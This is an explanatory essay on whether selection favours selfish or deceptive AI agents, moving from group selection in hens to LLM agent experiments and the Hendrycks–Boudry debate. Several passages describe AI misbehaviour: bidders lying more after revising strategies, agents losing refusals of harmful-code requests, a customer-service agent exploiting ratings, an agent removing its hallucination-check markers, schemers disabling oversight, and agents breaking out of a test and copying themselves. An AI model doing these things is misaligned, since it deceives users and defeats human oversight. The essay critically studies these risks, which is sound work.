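Animal breeders have met the same problem. Laying hens that share a cage may peck each other's feathers, which can lead to cannibalism. Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues explain in *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (2014) that hens with good genes for their own survival may also be more aggressive. A breeder who picks the best individuals can then reduce the survival of their cage mates, and possibly of the whole population.

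From 1982, William Muir bred White Leghorns in a different way. He put the daughters of each father together in a shared cage and selected or rejected the whole family, judging it by the results of the group. Muir (1996), in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages*, reports how the hens changed between the second and sixth generations:

| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
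| Deaths per year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average survival during the year | 169 days | 348 days |
| Eggs per living hen per day | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival had occurred by the third generation. More than half of the increase in eggs came from hens living longer. At the old laying rate, a hen would have laid about 180 eggs in 348 days.

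For comparison, Muir kept an unselected line in one-bird cages, where hens could not peck each other. In the sixth generation, 9.1 percent of these hens died, about the same as in the selected line's shared cages. Muir concluded that trimming the selected hens' beaks, the usual protection against pecking, would not reduce deaths further. But this comparison doesn't show how mortality in shared cages would have changed without selection, so other causes could explain part of the fall from 68 percent.

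Retellings of this experiment often include a second line of hens that does not appear in the 1996 report. According to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection*, Muir also bred from the most productive hen in each cage, and after six generations had produced "a nation of psychopaths" that laid fewer eggs.

The aggressive hens in these accounts may come from a companion study. *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Craig and Muir, 1996) compared the behaviour of the selected hens, the unselected line and a commercial strain, all with intact beaks, in cages of one and 12 birds. *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits*, a lecture on animal breeding, labels the commercial strain "individual selected". It shows a cage of these hens with 6 of 12 still alive, next to a cage of Muir's hens with all 12 alive. The birds clearly differed, but they also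 came from different stock, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the selection method.

Experiments with quail allow a fairer comparison. *Interaction of direct and social genetic effects with feeding regime* describes two lines that breeders selected for weight at six weeks while the birds competed for limited food. In one line, the breeders considered only the effect of a bird's genes on its own weight. This line did not get heavier over 23 rounds of selection, and deaths increased by about 0.32 per hatch. In the other line, they also counted the effect of a bird's genes on its companions' weight, and the birds' weight increased by about 0.52 grams per hatch.

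### Why choosing the best layer can backfire

Breeders treat an animal's effect on others as a trait of its own, which *Methods to address poultry robustness and welfare issues through breeding* calls the associative effect. In a cage of $n$ hens, let $D_i$ be the effect of hen $i$'s genes on her own laying and $S_i$ their effect on the laying of each cage mate. Her total effect is

$T_i = D_i+(n-1)S_i$

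Suppose an aggressive hen in a 12-hen cage lays 20 more eggs per year than a peaceful one but causes each of her 11 cage mates to lay 5 fewer. She will be the best layer in the cage, although the cage as a whole produces 35 fewer eggs. If the breeder selects her for her laying and fills the next cages with hens like her, each hen will gain 20 eggs from her own aggression and lose 55 to that of the others, so she will lay 35 fewer eggs than a hen in a peaceful cage.

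Harm to cage mates does not always reverse the result in this way. For unrelated cage mates, selecting the best individuals lowers average laying only if

$\mathrm{Var}(D)+(n-1)\,\mathrm{Cov}(D,S) < 0$

Selecting the best layers makes the next generation worse only if the covariance is negative, meaning that hens with good genes for their own laying tend to harm the others, and this harm outweighs the direct gain. *Genetic improvement of socially affected traits* gives an example with groups of eight, in which the correlation between an animal's own performance and its total effect is about −0.12. Since the response is intensity times correlation times standard deviation, choosing the best performers makes the next generation slightly worse. Ellen and colleagues report a real case in flour beetles, where individual selection for larger populations produced smaller ones in the next generation.

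Muir's method worked because it scored whole cages, and a cage full of dying hens lays few eggs. If hens had been scored individually, the deaths of a hen's cagemates would have been a side effect that didn't lower her score. The hens in a cage also had the same father, so an aggressive family mostly harmed its own members and its own chance of being chosen.

For artificial agents, the side effects of selection depend largely on who shares the test environment. An agent tested alone, like a hen caged alone, has nobody to harm, so selection can change how it treats others only through another trait that affects its score. Agents that share an environment but are scored separately are more like individually selected hens. If fitness is relative, harming a rival even improves an agent's own rank. Scoring whole groups, as Muir did, counts only harm within the group, so it would not have protected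 anyone outside the cage.

### Bidders that rewrite their own strategy

Customers are outside the group in this sense. In *Evolving Deception*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied language-model agents that competed for contracts. They wrote 50 scenarios, each with a client's request and two bidders with private lists of their real abilities, costs and deadlines. In one scenario, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. Neither developer can honestly promise this, because one is within budget but needs 21 days, and the other needs only 10 days but charges at least $6,500.

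GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, played the client and chose a winner using only the bidders' statements. As the auditor, it also compared each statement with the bidder's private list and counted false claims. In a check of 50 sessions, human experts agreed with 96 percent of the client's choices and largely agreed with the auditor.

Ying and colleagues tested six models from 2025 with instructions that either explicitly allowed deception or told the bidder only to highlight its strengths and persuade the client. After a five-turn session, each agent read the record, considered why it had won or lost, and rewrote its strategy once. The table shows the results when the instructions didn't mention deception.

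| Model | Contracts won, before and after | Sessions with a false claim, before and after | Turns with a false claim, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 8% → 44% | 88% → 94% | 52% → 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4% → 20% | 84% → 92% | 40% → 60% |
| Kimi-K2 | 2% → 32% | 88% → 92% | 44% → 56% |
| GPT-5 | 6% → 48% | 94% → 98% | 64% → 78% |
| Grok-4 | 10% → 40% | 86% → 90% | 36% → 48% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 4% → 36% | 90% → 96% | 54% → 70% |

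The agents made false claims in most sessions from the start, so the share of sessions with a false claim had little room to rise. The share of turns with a false claim increased more, from 48 to 63 percent on average. When the instructions allowed deception, between 90 and 98 percent of sessions contained a false claim both before and after the revision.

This comparison has problems. The "before" figures are identical to those from a separate test in which each bidder made only one statement. In that test, the share of sessions with a false claim should by definition equal the share of turns with one, but the two differ widely. Hardly any bidder won, although the client, according to its published instructions, should name one of the two as the winner. When bidders debated over several turns without revising their strategies, one of them always won, and 34 to 64 percent of their turns contained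 a false claim. The share after revision, 48 to 78 percent, is still higher, but the effect of revision is less certain than it appears from the table.

In a smaller experiment with three models and ten scenarios, the researchers steered some agents towards honesty and others towards deception, and tested strategies developed in one scenario on the other nine. Gemini and Qwen won every time with deceptive strategies, and Qwen won 67 percent of the time with an honest one. Both kinds of strategy were a large improvement over unrevised agents, which won only 11 to 22 percent of the time.

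Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an "evolutionarily stable strategy", meaning one that rare alternatives can't displace once it is common. Their experiment can't show this, because it has no population in which strategies could displace one another. No agent was copied or discarded. Each revised its own instructions once and kept the new version without a test of whether it was better. Every agent therefore left exactly one successor, so the covariance term in Price's equation was zero and all of the change came from the rewriting.

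Selection would favour deception only if more deceptive agents also won more often, and the published figures don't show whether they do. Seven pairs of models debated without revising their strategies and without explicit permission to deceive. The more successful bidder made false claims in a larger share of its turns in four pairs and in a smaller share in three. After the models revised their strategies, the correlation between this share and the number of contracts won was about 0.44 across the six models, well short of the 0.81 it would have to exceed to be significant with so few models. Differences between models are also a poor guide to what would happen among variants of a single model. A proper test would keep many variants, copy the ones that win and measure their honesty over several rounds.

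Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out long-term reputation, which could put liars at a disadvantage. They also note that an automatic auditor may be biased or miss subtle deception. They didn't test any remedies.

### Losing refusals while getting better at code

A language model's refusal of harmful requests is another trait that a score for useful work does not count. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, measured refusals before and after several kinds of self-improvement, using RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful software.

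In one experiment, a coding agent worked through real programming problems for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. The agent used a Qwen model whose 480 billion weights stayed fixed. It refused 99.4 percent of the harmful requests without the notes, but only 54.4 percent with them. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 percent. As with the bidders, there was one agent and no competition for places, so the drop in refusals came from the notes rather than from selection.

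Models that trained on problems they invented themselves also became less safe, even when the problems contained nothing harmful. Shao and colleagues followed two of these models for 200 training steps and found that their safety declined gradually. A simulated customer-service agent changed more abruptly. It behaved acceptably for about 50 rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. From then on it treated refunds as a way to earn good ratings, which is closer to exploiting the rating than to a side effect.

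The experiment most like selection used AFlow, a program that searches for better *workflows*, the sequences of steps a language model follows to do a task. It started with a single step that wrote an answer. Over 20 rounds, it altered workflows and scored them on ordinary programming exercises, and the researchers kept the best one. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3 to 5.6 percent, and their success rate rose from 54.4 to 83.1 percent.

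The winning workflow, which looked harmless, had the model write three solutions independently and then choose or combine them. This helps with programming exercises because at least one solution is more likely to be right. With a harmful request, it gives the model three chances to comply. If the model refused independently 36.3 percent of the time on each attempt, and always chose an answer over a refusal in the last step, only 4.8 percent of requests would end in refusal, close to the measured 5.6 percent. This is only a rough check, because attempts at the same request aren't independent. Shao and colleagues also found that the model tended to choose detailed answers in the last step. In one case, it chose a program that communicated with an attacker's server over one that only printed messages pretending to do so.

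This looks like a correlated response, since the same change improved the score and reduced refusals. But Shao and colleagues report refusal rates only for the first workflow and the winner of one search. Without the rates for the rejected workflows, they can't tell whether higher scores generally went with fewer refusals or this winner was an unlucky case. When the last step included an instruction to consider safety, the refusal rate rose only to 13.1 percent.

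## Whether selection favours selfish agents

People who say that selection favours selfish agents may be making either of two arguments. The first is about motives in training. A program that copies high scorers selects agents only by their behaviour, so it may copy one that does the right thing for the wrong reason. The second is about competition outside training, among the AI systems that companies and armies choose to use. These arguments need different evidence, because training could produce a badly motivated agent even if the world had only one developer, and competition could spread a harmful product that has no motives.

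### Red doors and blue doors

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to navigate mazes. It scores 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door in training is red. An agent that goes to doors and an agent that goes to anything red would both get perfect scores. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first would go to a door and the second to a red object.

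Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the purpose a system was optimized for from the goal, if any, that the system itself pursues. A bottle cap has the purpose of keeping water in, but it has no goal. They count a system as an *optimizer* only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for one that does well on an objective it explicitly represents. They call an optimizer produced by training a *mesa-optimizer*, and its objective can differ from the score used to train it. Blondie24, the checkers program, comes close to this. Its designers wrote the search, but the ratings of positions that guided it came from selection for winning games.

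An agent is *pseudo-aligned* if its objective agrees with the score on the training tasks but not in every situation it might meet later. It is unclear how often training produces such agents. Hubinger and colleagues admit that the conditions under which training produces optimizers are very poorly understood, and they only assume that an agent that searches will also have a coherent objective.

Selection can't favour either of the two maze agents while every door is red. Suppose a population of 100 has 60 agents that go to doors and 40 that go to red things, and all of them solve every maze. Their shares then change only by chance. Without mutation, one type eventually takes over, and there is a 40 percent chance that it is the type that goes to red things. Now suppose that one maze in 20 has a blue door and a red decoy. The agents that go to red things solve only 95 percent of the mazes,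 so under fitness-proportional selection the ratio of these agents to the others falls by about 5 percent per round, reaching a tenth of its starting value after 45 rounds. Selection can act on a small difference in behaviour, but only if the difference occurs during the test.

### Three kinds of motive that fit a high score

In 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the *behavioural selection model* to predict which motives training will produce. As the follow-up *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* explains, it applies to *cognitive patterns*, meaning whatever inside an AI drives its choice of actions. The model asks which patterns act during training in ways that lead to their own selection, so that they still have influence in deployment, when people put the AI to use. It gives three main answers:

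| Pattern | What it aims for | What it would tend to do in deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | Reward, or being selected, for its own sake | Look for new ways to get reward |
| Schemer | Power for some long-term goal, with selection as a means | Disable oversight or take control when it can |
| Kludge | A collection of narrower aims that happened to score well in training | Keep to those aims, and cope badly with new strategies |

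If only one way of behaving gets the top score, all three agents behave identically in training. They would all cheat wherever cheating raises the score, for instance by writing a test's expected answers into a program. An agent that really wants what its designers want belongs in the table only if the score is accurate. Where cheating raises the score, that agent scores lower than the others, and selection works against it.

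The difference matters for cases like node 114, the evolved coding agent that removed the markers its hallucination check relied on. A kludge might make that edit because tidier code had scored well before, and a schemer might make it to weaken human oversight. The score of 2.0 doesn't distinguish between them. But a more capable fitness-seeker would find ways of getting reward that nobody had thought of, whereas a kludge probably would not.

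The same disagreement arose over a larger incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke out of a test of their hacking skills and attacked the company Hugging Face. A reader commenting on Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, called this functional self-preservation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, judged that the agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). That fits agents that want a high score better than agents that want to survive, although a schemer would also want to understand the scorer.

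### What decides between motives that tie

When several motives would earn the same score, something other than the score has to determine which one the agent ends up with. Bayes' rule describes the situation:

$P(m \mid \text{high score}) \propto P(m)\,P(\text{high score} \mid m)$

Here $P(m)$ is the *prior* probability of motive $m$, or how often training would produce it without selection for score. Suppose, for illustration, that 70 percent of candidate agents are kludges, 25 percent fitness-seekers and 5 percent schemers. If all of them score high, selection doesn't change these shares. If the tasks are so varied that half of the kludges fail, the shares among the high scorers become 54, 38 and 8 percent. Harder tests can therefore favour agents with general motives, good or bad, because a general motive still works on tasks where a collection of habits fails.

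Nobody knows the prior probabilities of harmless and scheming motives. One reason to expect harmless ones is that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone trains them to act. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that these models need concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape what they want as well. It grants that an AI can understand honesty without caring about it. One reason to expect scheming is that almost any long-term goal would give an agent a reason to scheme, so there are a great many possible schemers. Their number is only weak evidence of how often training produces one.

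Some motives are also easier to learn. Red is easier to recognise than a door, so agents that go to red things may solve their first mazes sooner. Population-based training copies whatever improves the score soonest, and it could fill the population with these agents before the others catch up. Gradient descent alone has a similar tendency, because it moves in small steps and exerts little pressure to replace a motive that already scores well. This should disadvantage schemers, at least early on. Scheming helps an agent only once it understands that someone is training it and can plan beyond the current task, and partial understanding may not help at all. An agent that acquires this understanding for other reasons doesn't face this obstacle.

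Even a correct account of selection would be incomplete. The follow-up essay says that the model leaves out how an AI's own reflection shapes its motives, though reflection might be their main cause. It also predicts that motives will change during deployment once AIs have better memory and communicate more with each other, much as human culture changes what people want.

### Does the comparison with evolution hold?

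Hubinger and colleagues argue that a process that selects for one thing can produce minds that want something else, and they use humans as an example. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but few people care how common their genes are, and some decide not to have children.

Critics argue that the comparison with evolution fails because training differs from it in several ways. Evolution could change only the genes that build a brain, whereas gradient descent changes the network's weights directly. Evolution had no library of human writing to start from. Boudry quotes the researcher Eric Drexler, who points out that selection in machine learning works on parameters, architectures and training procedures, not on "whole systems facing survival pressures".

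Hubinger and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote in a footnote that they don't expect the analogy to survive intense scrutiny, and they offered it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof. The maze example doesn't depend on the analogy. Two motives that produce the same behaviour in every training maze get the same score from any method. They also get the same gradient wherever small changes to them have the same effect on the score. Finer control over the weights doesn't add information that the mazes lack. Drexler's point is also weaker for the methods in this report than for ordinary training, because population-based training and the Darwin Gödel Machine keep or discard whole agents.

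The critics have a better case against using the comparison to predict what motives agents will have. Animals want to stay alive because those that didn't left fewer descendants. An agent in a population gets copied for its score, and in most of the experiments so far it could do nothing else to affect its chances. There is therefore reason to expect selection to favour a drive to score, but not a fear of deletion. According to Boudry, current AI systems have no such drives, and a language model that nobody prompts will sit idle forever. This is true, but an agent may run for hours once started, and its motives can matter during that time.

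Selecting agents by score does not remove those with a selfish motive if they behave well in every test, but this doesn't mean selection favours them over agents with a harmless motive. The argument about motives therefore supports a weaker conclusion than people usually draw from it.

### Hendrycks on competition between AIs

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, looks at competition after training. His premises are that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both are true, the most influential AIs will probably be selfish, whatever their designers intended.

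Showing that AIs will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection is the easy part of the argument. AIs will vary because armies, companies and individuals adapt them to their own needs. New AIs will resemble old ones, since even a developer who starts from scratch reuses architectures, data and training environments that worked before. And some AIs will spread further than others, because buyers adopt them and rivals imitate them.

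It is harder to show that selection will be dominant, meaning that competition will override what careful people want. Hendrycks describes a company that has an AI write its advertisements. Staff check everything at first. After a year with hardly any corrections, they stop checking and give the AI broader tasks, and later perhaps a budget and the power to hire. A rival that keeps its human checks is slower and more expensive, so it either drops them or loses business, even though nobody involved wants to lose control.

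The strongest part of his case compares two equally capable AIs, one instructed never to break the law and the other instructed not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that would be profitable and safe. It may rarely do so, but as long as it judges these cases well, it will do at least as well as the first on any measure of profit. A responsible developer can't prevent this alone, since less responsible ones will sell AIs with looser instructions. A similar argument applies to shutdown. Of two AIs, the one that is more awkward to switch off is more likely to still be running a year later, even if nobody designed it to resist.

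Hendrycks then considers why selection might favour kindness to humans instead. In biology, helping relatives can spread if

$r b > c$

where $r$ is the relatedness between the two animals, $b$ the benefit to the one that receives help and $c$ the cost to the helper. Humans and AIs are so different that $r$ is close to zero. Helping someone who will return the favour also pays, but only while humans have something to offer. Competition between groups favours those whose members cooperate, but a group of AIs may do better without people in it, and selection of whole groups offers no protection to outsiders, as with Muir's hens. Finally, AIs might discover morality by reasoning. For that to protect humans, there must be moral truths that reason can find, following them must be good for humans, and AIs must choose to follow them. Hendrycks thinks each of these could be true but that it would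 be folly to rely on all three.

All of this applies to a future in which AIs no longer depend on people. As long as people decide which AIs to copy, AIs can spread by helping people, regardless of relatedness.

### What "selfish" means in this argument

Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps an AI spread its own information, often at the expense of others. The AI need not intend anything. He says an AI often behaves selfishly when it takes over a task and a person loses their job. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which draws on his paper, extends the term to an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder for humans to interpret.

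Selection favours traits that help an AI spread, so it is hardly surprising that it favours selfishness in the sense of spreading at someone's expense. A popular washing machine that puts a laundry out of business would also be selfish in this sense, though it has no motives. Hendrycks concludes that the most influential AIs will have no motivation to cooperate with humans, but this doesn't follow from the definition, because spreading at someone's expense is not the same as not caring about people.

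His historical evidence has the same gap. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, followed rules that people could read. Later systems learned for themselves and performed better, and developers accepted understanding them less. In this case, competition did weaken a property that makes AI safer. But an AI that nobody can inspect isn't necessarily selfish, though any selfishness would be harder to notice.

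### The people who do the choosing

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, the economist Tyler Cowen asked why someone with such an extreme conclusion offered no formal model, when evolutionary biology and economics are full of them. He wanted any model to include two things, one of which was that people copy and recommend AIs that please them, at least in the early days. He allowed that some people might choose a ruthless AI, but he doubted that everyone wants ruthless employees and said he doesn't.

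Cowen's other point was that people can give AIs incentives, as an employer does with staff whose effort is hard to observe. Economists call this a principal-agent problem. If the agent doesn't mind risk, the employer can in principle let it bear the whole gain or loss from its work, and it will work as hard as an owner would. An agent that dislikes risk will need some protection and will put in too little effort, though often still a fair amount. An AI that did nothing useful would lose its funding. This works only if the AI values something people can give or withhold, and if people can measure the results. Cowen limits the point to the early part of the process, so it doesn't answer Hendrycks's worry about AIs that no longer need people.

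A toy calculation shows why a model would help. Suppose AIs with loose constraints start with 1 percent of a market, and that in each product generation they gain customers at a rate 10 percent higher than strict ones. They will hold half of the market after 49 generations. Now let $q$ be the share of loose AIs that buyers catch misbehaving and drop in each generation. The ratio of loose to strict AIs then changes by the factor

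$1.1\,(1-q)$

per generation. This is below 1 if $q$ is above 9.1 percent, and loose AIs die out instead. Hendrycks and Cowen can both be right about what they describe, because the result depends on the advantage of breaking rules and on how often buyers find out and object. If the buyer profits from the misconduct and a stranger pays for it, $q$ could be close to zero.

### Dogs, airlines and cigarettes

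In *The Selfish Machine?* (*Philosophical Studies*), Boudry and Friederich agree that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too, and people have bred many dogs to be meek and obedient. People often kill dogs that attack someone, or keep them from breeding. Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions. He uses the minimal definition of natural selection to show that it applies to AI, then predicts selfishness from what happens in nature, where no one chooses the parents.

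Boudry and Friederich call a species *domesticated* if people control its reproduction and *feral* once it has escaped that control. By this standard, AI is still domesticated. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing with other models in the wild. They add that AI development also differs from typical evolution because engineers foresee some of the effects of their changes, make large leaps instead of small steps, and borrow ideas from rivals, so lineages mix.

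In *The Selfish Machine*, a summary of the paper, Boudry (2025) cites two industries that became safer to answer the objection that competition might still produce dangerous products no one wants. Airlines compete fiercely, but passengers care about safety, and the 1988 bombing of a Pan Am plane over Lockerbie contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became very safe, mainly because the public feared radiation. Nations compete too, but none would benefit from an AI that might turn against its makers.

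These examples show that competition can favour safety, but both industries had unusually strong checks. Plane crashes are public, and passengers risk their own lives when they choose an airline. In nuclear power, by Boudry's own account, draconian regulation accounted for much of the safety. Cigarette manufacturers, as he acknowledges elsewhere, designed their products to be as addictive as possible. He blames their desire for profit rather than blind evolution, and he may be right, but the product is equally harmful under either explanation.

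Boudry and Friederich say that domesticated AIs are not necessarily safe. An army could breed AIs for killing and keep full control over which ones it copies. Their reply does refute the inference that AIs will become selfish merely because they vary, inherit traits and compete.

They also discuss an AI that knows what its breeders want and hides its selfishness. They think this scenario risks being circular, because an AI that deceives its breeders in order to survive must already be selfish. Evolution could have made it selfish only if selfishness built up over many generations without anyone noticing and selecting against it, and they know of no good reason to expect that.

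The argument about motives avoids the circularity. Training might produce a schemer by chance, or because a schemer's motives are easy to reach, and selection would then fail to remove it. Boudry and Friederich accept that this could lead to catastrophe but say it would not be a Darwinian one. They are right that selection would not have created the motive, but a breeder would still have copied the agent.

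### What breeders cannot observe

The debate continued in 2026 in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, in *Evolvable AI*, distinguish *breeder* scenarios, in which humans set the fitness criteria and control reproduction, from *ecosystem* scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, notes that this is nearly the same as his own distinction between domesticated and feral. Both sides agree that ecosystem selection is dangerous. One example is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. It produced parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception, although no one had selected for them.

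Müller and colleagues disagree with Boudry about how much control breeders have. They point out that animal breeders select for traits such as milk or fur, which don't make the animals harder to control, whereas AI developers select for intelligence, and people's advantage in intelligence makes control possible. Boudry replies that decades of selection have made chess computers far stronger than any human player without making them harder to control. But a chess program can only choose moves on a board, so it is a poor guide to agents that can write code and use the internet.

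Müller and colleagues also argue that anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so later users may select for attracting attention or getting past filters even if the original company selected for docility. Boudry answers that medieval farmers and dog owners didn't coordinate their breeding either, and that many breeders with different tastes make it less likely that all AIs will evolve in the same direction. This is a reasonable point about averages, but it is less reassuring if one dangerous lineage is enough to do great harm.

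In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues put more weight on a different limit. Breeders can judge a complex AI only by its outward behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If an agent fails disastrously in one task out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 tasks will miss the problem about 90 percent of the time. Boudry concedes in *What Does AI Want?* that judging by behaviour is "not without risk", but says that breeders worked the same way until recently, without understanding genes. Unlike a dog, however, a scheming AI might behave well because it has recognised a test, and more tests of the same kind would then not expose it.

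Müller and colleagues see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, while Boudry correctly points out that humans chose the benchmarks that decide which agents have offspring. But node 114 arose under this kind of control. People chose the score and could inspect every line of code, and the agent that disabled the check still scored highest. People can therefore control how agents are selected without controlling which traits are passed on.

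The danger would be greater if AIs escaped. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly asked to, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They add that evolution did not produce these abilities. If such copies varied and spread, any incomplete attempt to eradicate them would favour the ones best at surviving it, just as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry agrees, and thinks such AIs will probably be released at some point, by accident or on purpose. But he expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, which neither side has won. He thinks this would threaten humanity's existence only if a single AI improved itself too fast for anyone to respond.

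### Observations that would separate the views

To learn which motive selection has copied, researchers need situations where different motives lead to different behaviour, like the maze with blue doors. A fitness-seeker should take up a new way of earning reward as soon as one appears, while a kludge should mostly miss it. A schemer should behave differently when it believes that no one can stop or correct it. Good results on ordinary safety tests can't settle the question, because training may improve the results without changing the motives behind them, as *From personas to intentions* warns. A test that the agent recognises can't settle it either. The most useful evidence would come from training agents to have known motives, mixing them into a population, and seeing which ones spread and whether the tests find them.

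A test of whether competition favours selfish AIs would measure the covariance between how widely an AI spreads and how much it harms others. Hendrycks's argument predicts a positive covariance where misconduct is advantageous and buyers don't notice or don't mind, while the domestication reply predicts a negative one where buyers want docile AIs and can recognise them. An experiment could vary how often buyers detect misconduct and whom it harms, then check whether the sign of the covariance changes. Researchers could also compare how fast otherwise similar products spread in real markets when one has weaker constraints.

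Trends over several generations of AI would also be evidence. Boudry argues that developers already retrain models that seem deceptive, and that newer models do better on alignment tests. His case would be stronger if deception also kept falling on new kinds of test not used in training. If it fell only on familiar tests, developers might be selecting for AIs that pass those tests rather than for honest ones. If selfish behaviour gradually rose despite efforts to select against it, that would be the Darwinian pattern that Boudry and Friederich say no one has given a good reason to expect.

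Whether AI is going feral is a separate question that depends on what counts as control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want measurable thresholds for deciding when a group of AI agents has become capable of evolving. The conditions for selection suggest looking for agents that copy themselves without permission, copies that inherit differences, and some lineages that spread faster because of those differences. The experiments that Müller and colleagues cite demonstrate copying, but not yet a population that evolves.

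## Making other goals count in selection

As long as people decide which agents to copy, they can select for more than the task score. To do this, they have to measure the damage each agent does and choose a rule for how that damage affects which agents they copy. Four common rules can select different agents from the same population.

Suppose six warehouse robots work in teams of two. A robot's task score is the number of boxes it delivers to its team's storeroom, and its damage is the number of boxes it crushes there.

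| Robot | Team | Boxes delivered | Boxes crushed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 13 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| D | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| E | 2 | 9 | 4 |
| F | 1 | 6 | 2 |

A program that copies the two robots with the most deliveries picks A and B. It could use one of these rules instead:

- A *weighted sum* multiplies the damage by a fixed weight and subtracts it from the task score. The program copies the two robots with the highest totals.
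- A *hard limit* disqualifies every robot that crushes more than one box. The program copies the two best of the rest.
- *Pareto selection* discards a robot only if another is at least as good on both counts and better on one. The program copies all the others.
- *Group scoring* counts the intact boxes in each storeroom at the end of the day. The program copies both members of the best team.

| Rule | Robots copied | Average delivered | Average crushed |
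|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | All six | 8.2 | 3.0 |
| Deliveries only | A, B | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Weighted sum, weight 0.5 | A, B | 11.5 | 5.5 |
| Weighted sum, weight 1 | B, C | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| Hard limit | C, D | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Pareto selection | A, B, C, D | 8.5 | 3.0 |
| Group scoring | B, E | 9.5 | 3.0 |

With a weight of 0.5, the penalty doesn't change which robots the program copies. It stops copying A only when the weight exceeds 0.75. At any weight, a high enough task score still makes up for any damage. At a weight of 1, for example, a robot that delivered 20 boxes and crushed 9 would rank first.

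A hard limit prevents this, but it treats B, which crushed two boxes, the same as A, which crushed nine. If every robot in an early generation exceeds the limit, the program cannot identify the ones closest to meeting it.

Pareto selection needs no weight, but it keeps A because no other robot delivers as much, so the average damage doesn't fall. It preserves a range of compromises, and the engineer still has to choose between them later. It also gets weaker with every added goal. If 100 agents vary at random on unrelated goals, about 5 of them survive on average when there are two goals, and about 44 when there are five.

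Group scoring works without anyone finding out which robot crushed which box, but it also leads the program to copy E only because E worked with B. Muir reduced this problem by caging hens of the same family together.

### Penalising side effects without listing them

The first three rules need a count of the damage. *Attainable utility preservation*, or AUP, avoids having to list every kind of damage by penalising an agent for changing what it could achieve on other goals. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, replace the reward $R$ for taking action $a$ in situation $s$ with

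$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a)-\dfrac{\lambda}{n}\displaystyle\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|$

Here $Q_i(s,a)$ is the future reward the agent could collect on extra goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing, $n$ is the number of extra goals, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

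Suppose there is one extra goal, on which the agent could collect 10 points if it did nothing now, but only 4 if it pushed a box into a corner, where the box would stay stuck. With $\lambda$ = 0.1, the penalty for this push is 0.6 points. A push that the agent can easily undo might leave 9.8 points within reach, and the penalty would be only 0.02. Because the formula uses the absolute difference, it also penalizes actions that increase what the agent could achieve.

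The extra goals don't have to resemble what people care about. Turner and colleagues expect that destroying something usually makes many different goals harder to reach, so we can detect the loss by using a random goal.

They tested AUP in SafeLife, a game in which living cells spread and die on a grid according to fixed rules. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced the game to measure side effects. The agent earns points for building or removing certain patterns, but fragile green patterns don't count towards its score. The researchers measured side effects by comparing the positions of the green cells at the end of a game with where they would have been without the agent. AUP used a single extra goal, which a small network generated from what the agent saw while moving at random.

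The table compares AUP with the same learning algorithm without a penalty. The last column describes a simpler penalty for every cell that differs from its starting state.

| Task | Reward with AUP | Side effects with AUP | Simpler penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | Higher | 28% | Few side effects, but less reward than AUP |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% | Far fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
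| Build among more green cells | Lower | 63% | Fewer side effects than AUP, but less reward |
| Build while new cells keep appearing | 111% | 39% | Usually no reward at all |

AUP reduced side effects on all four tasks. The simpler penalty did well on side effects where nothing moved by itself, because it measured almost the same thing as the test. When new cells kept appearing, it punished the agent for changes the agent hadn't caused.

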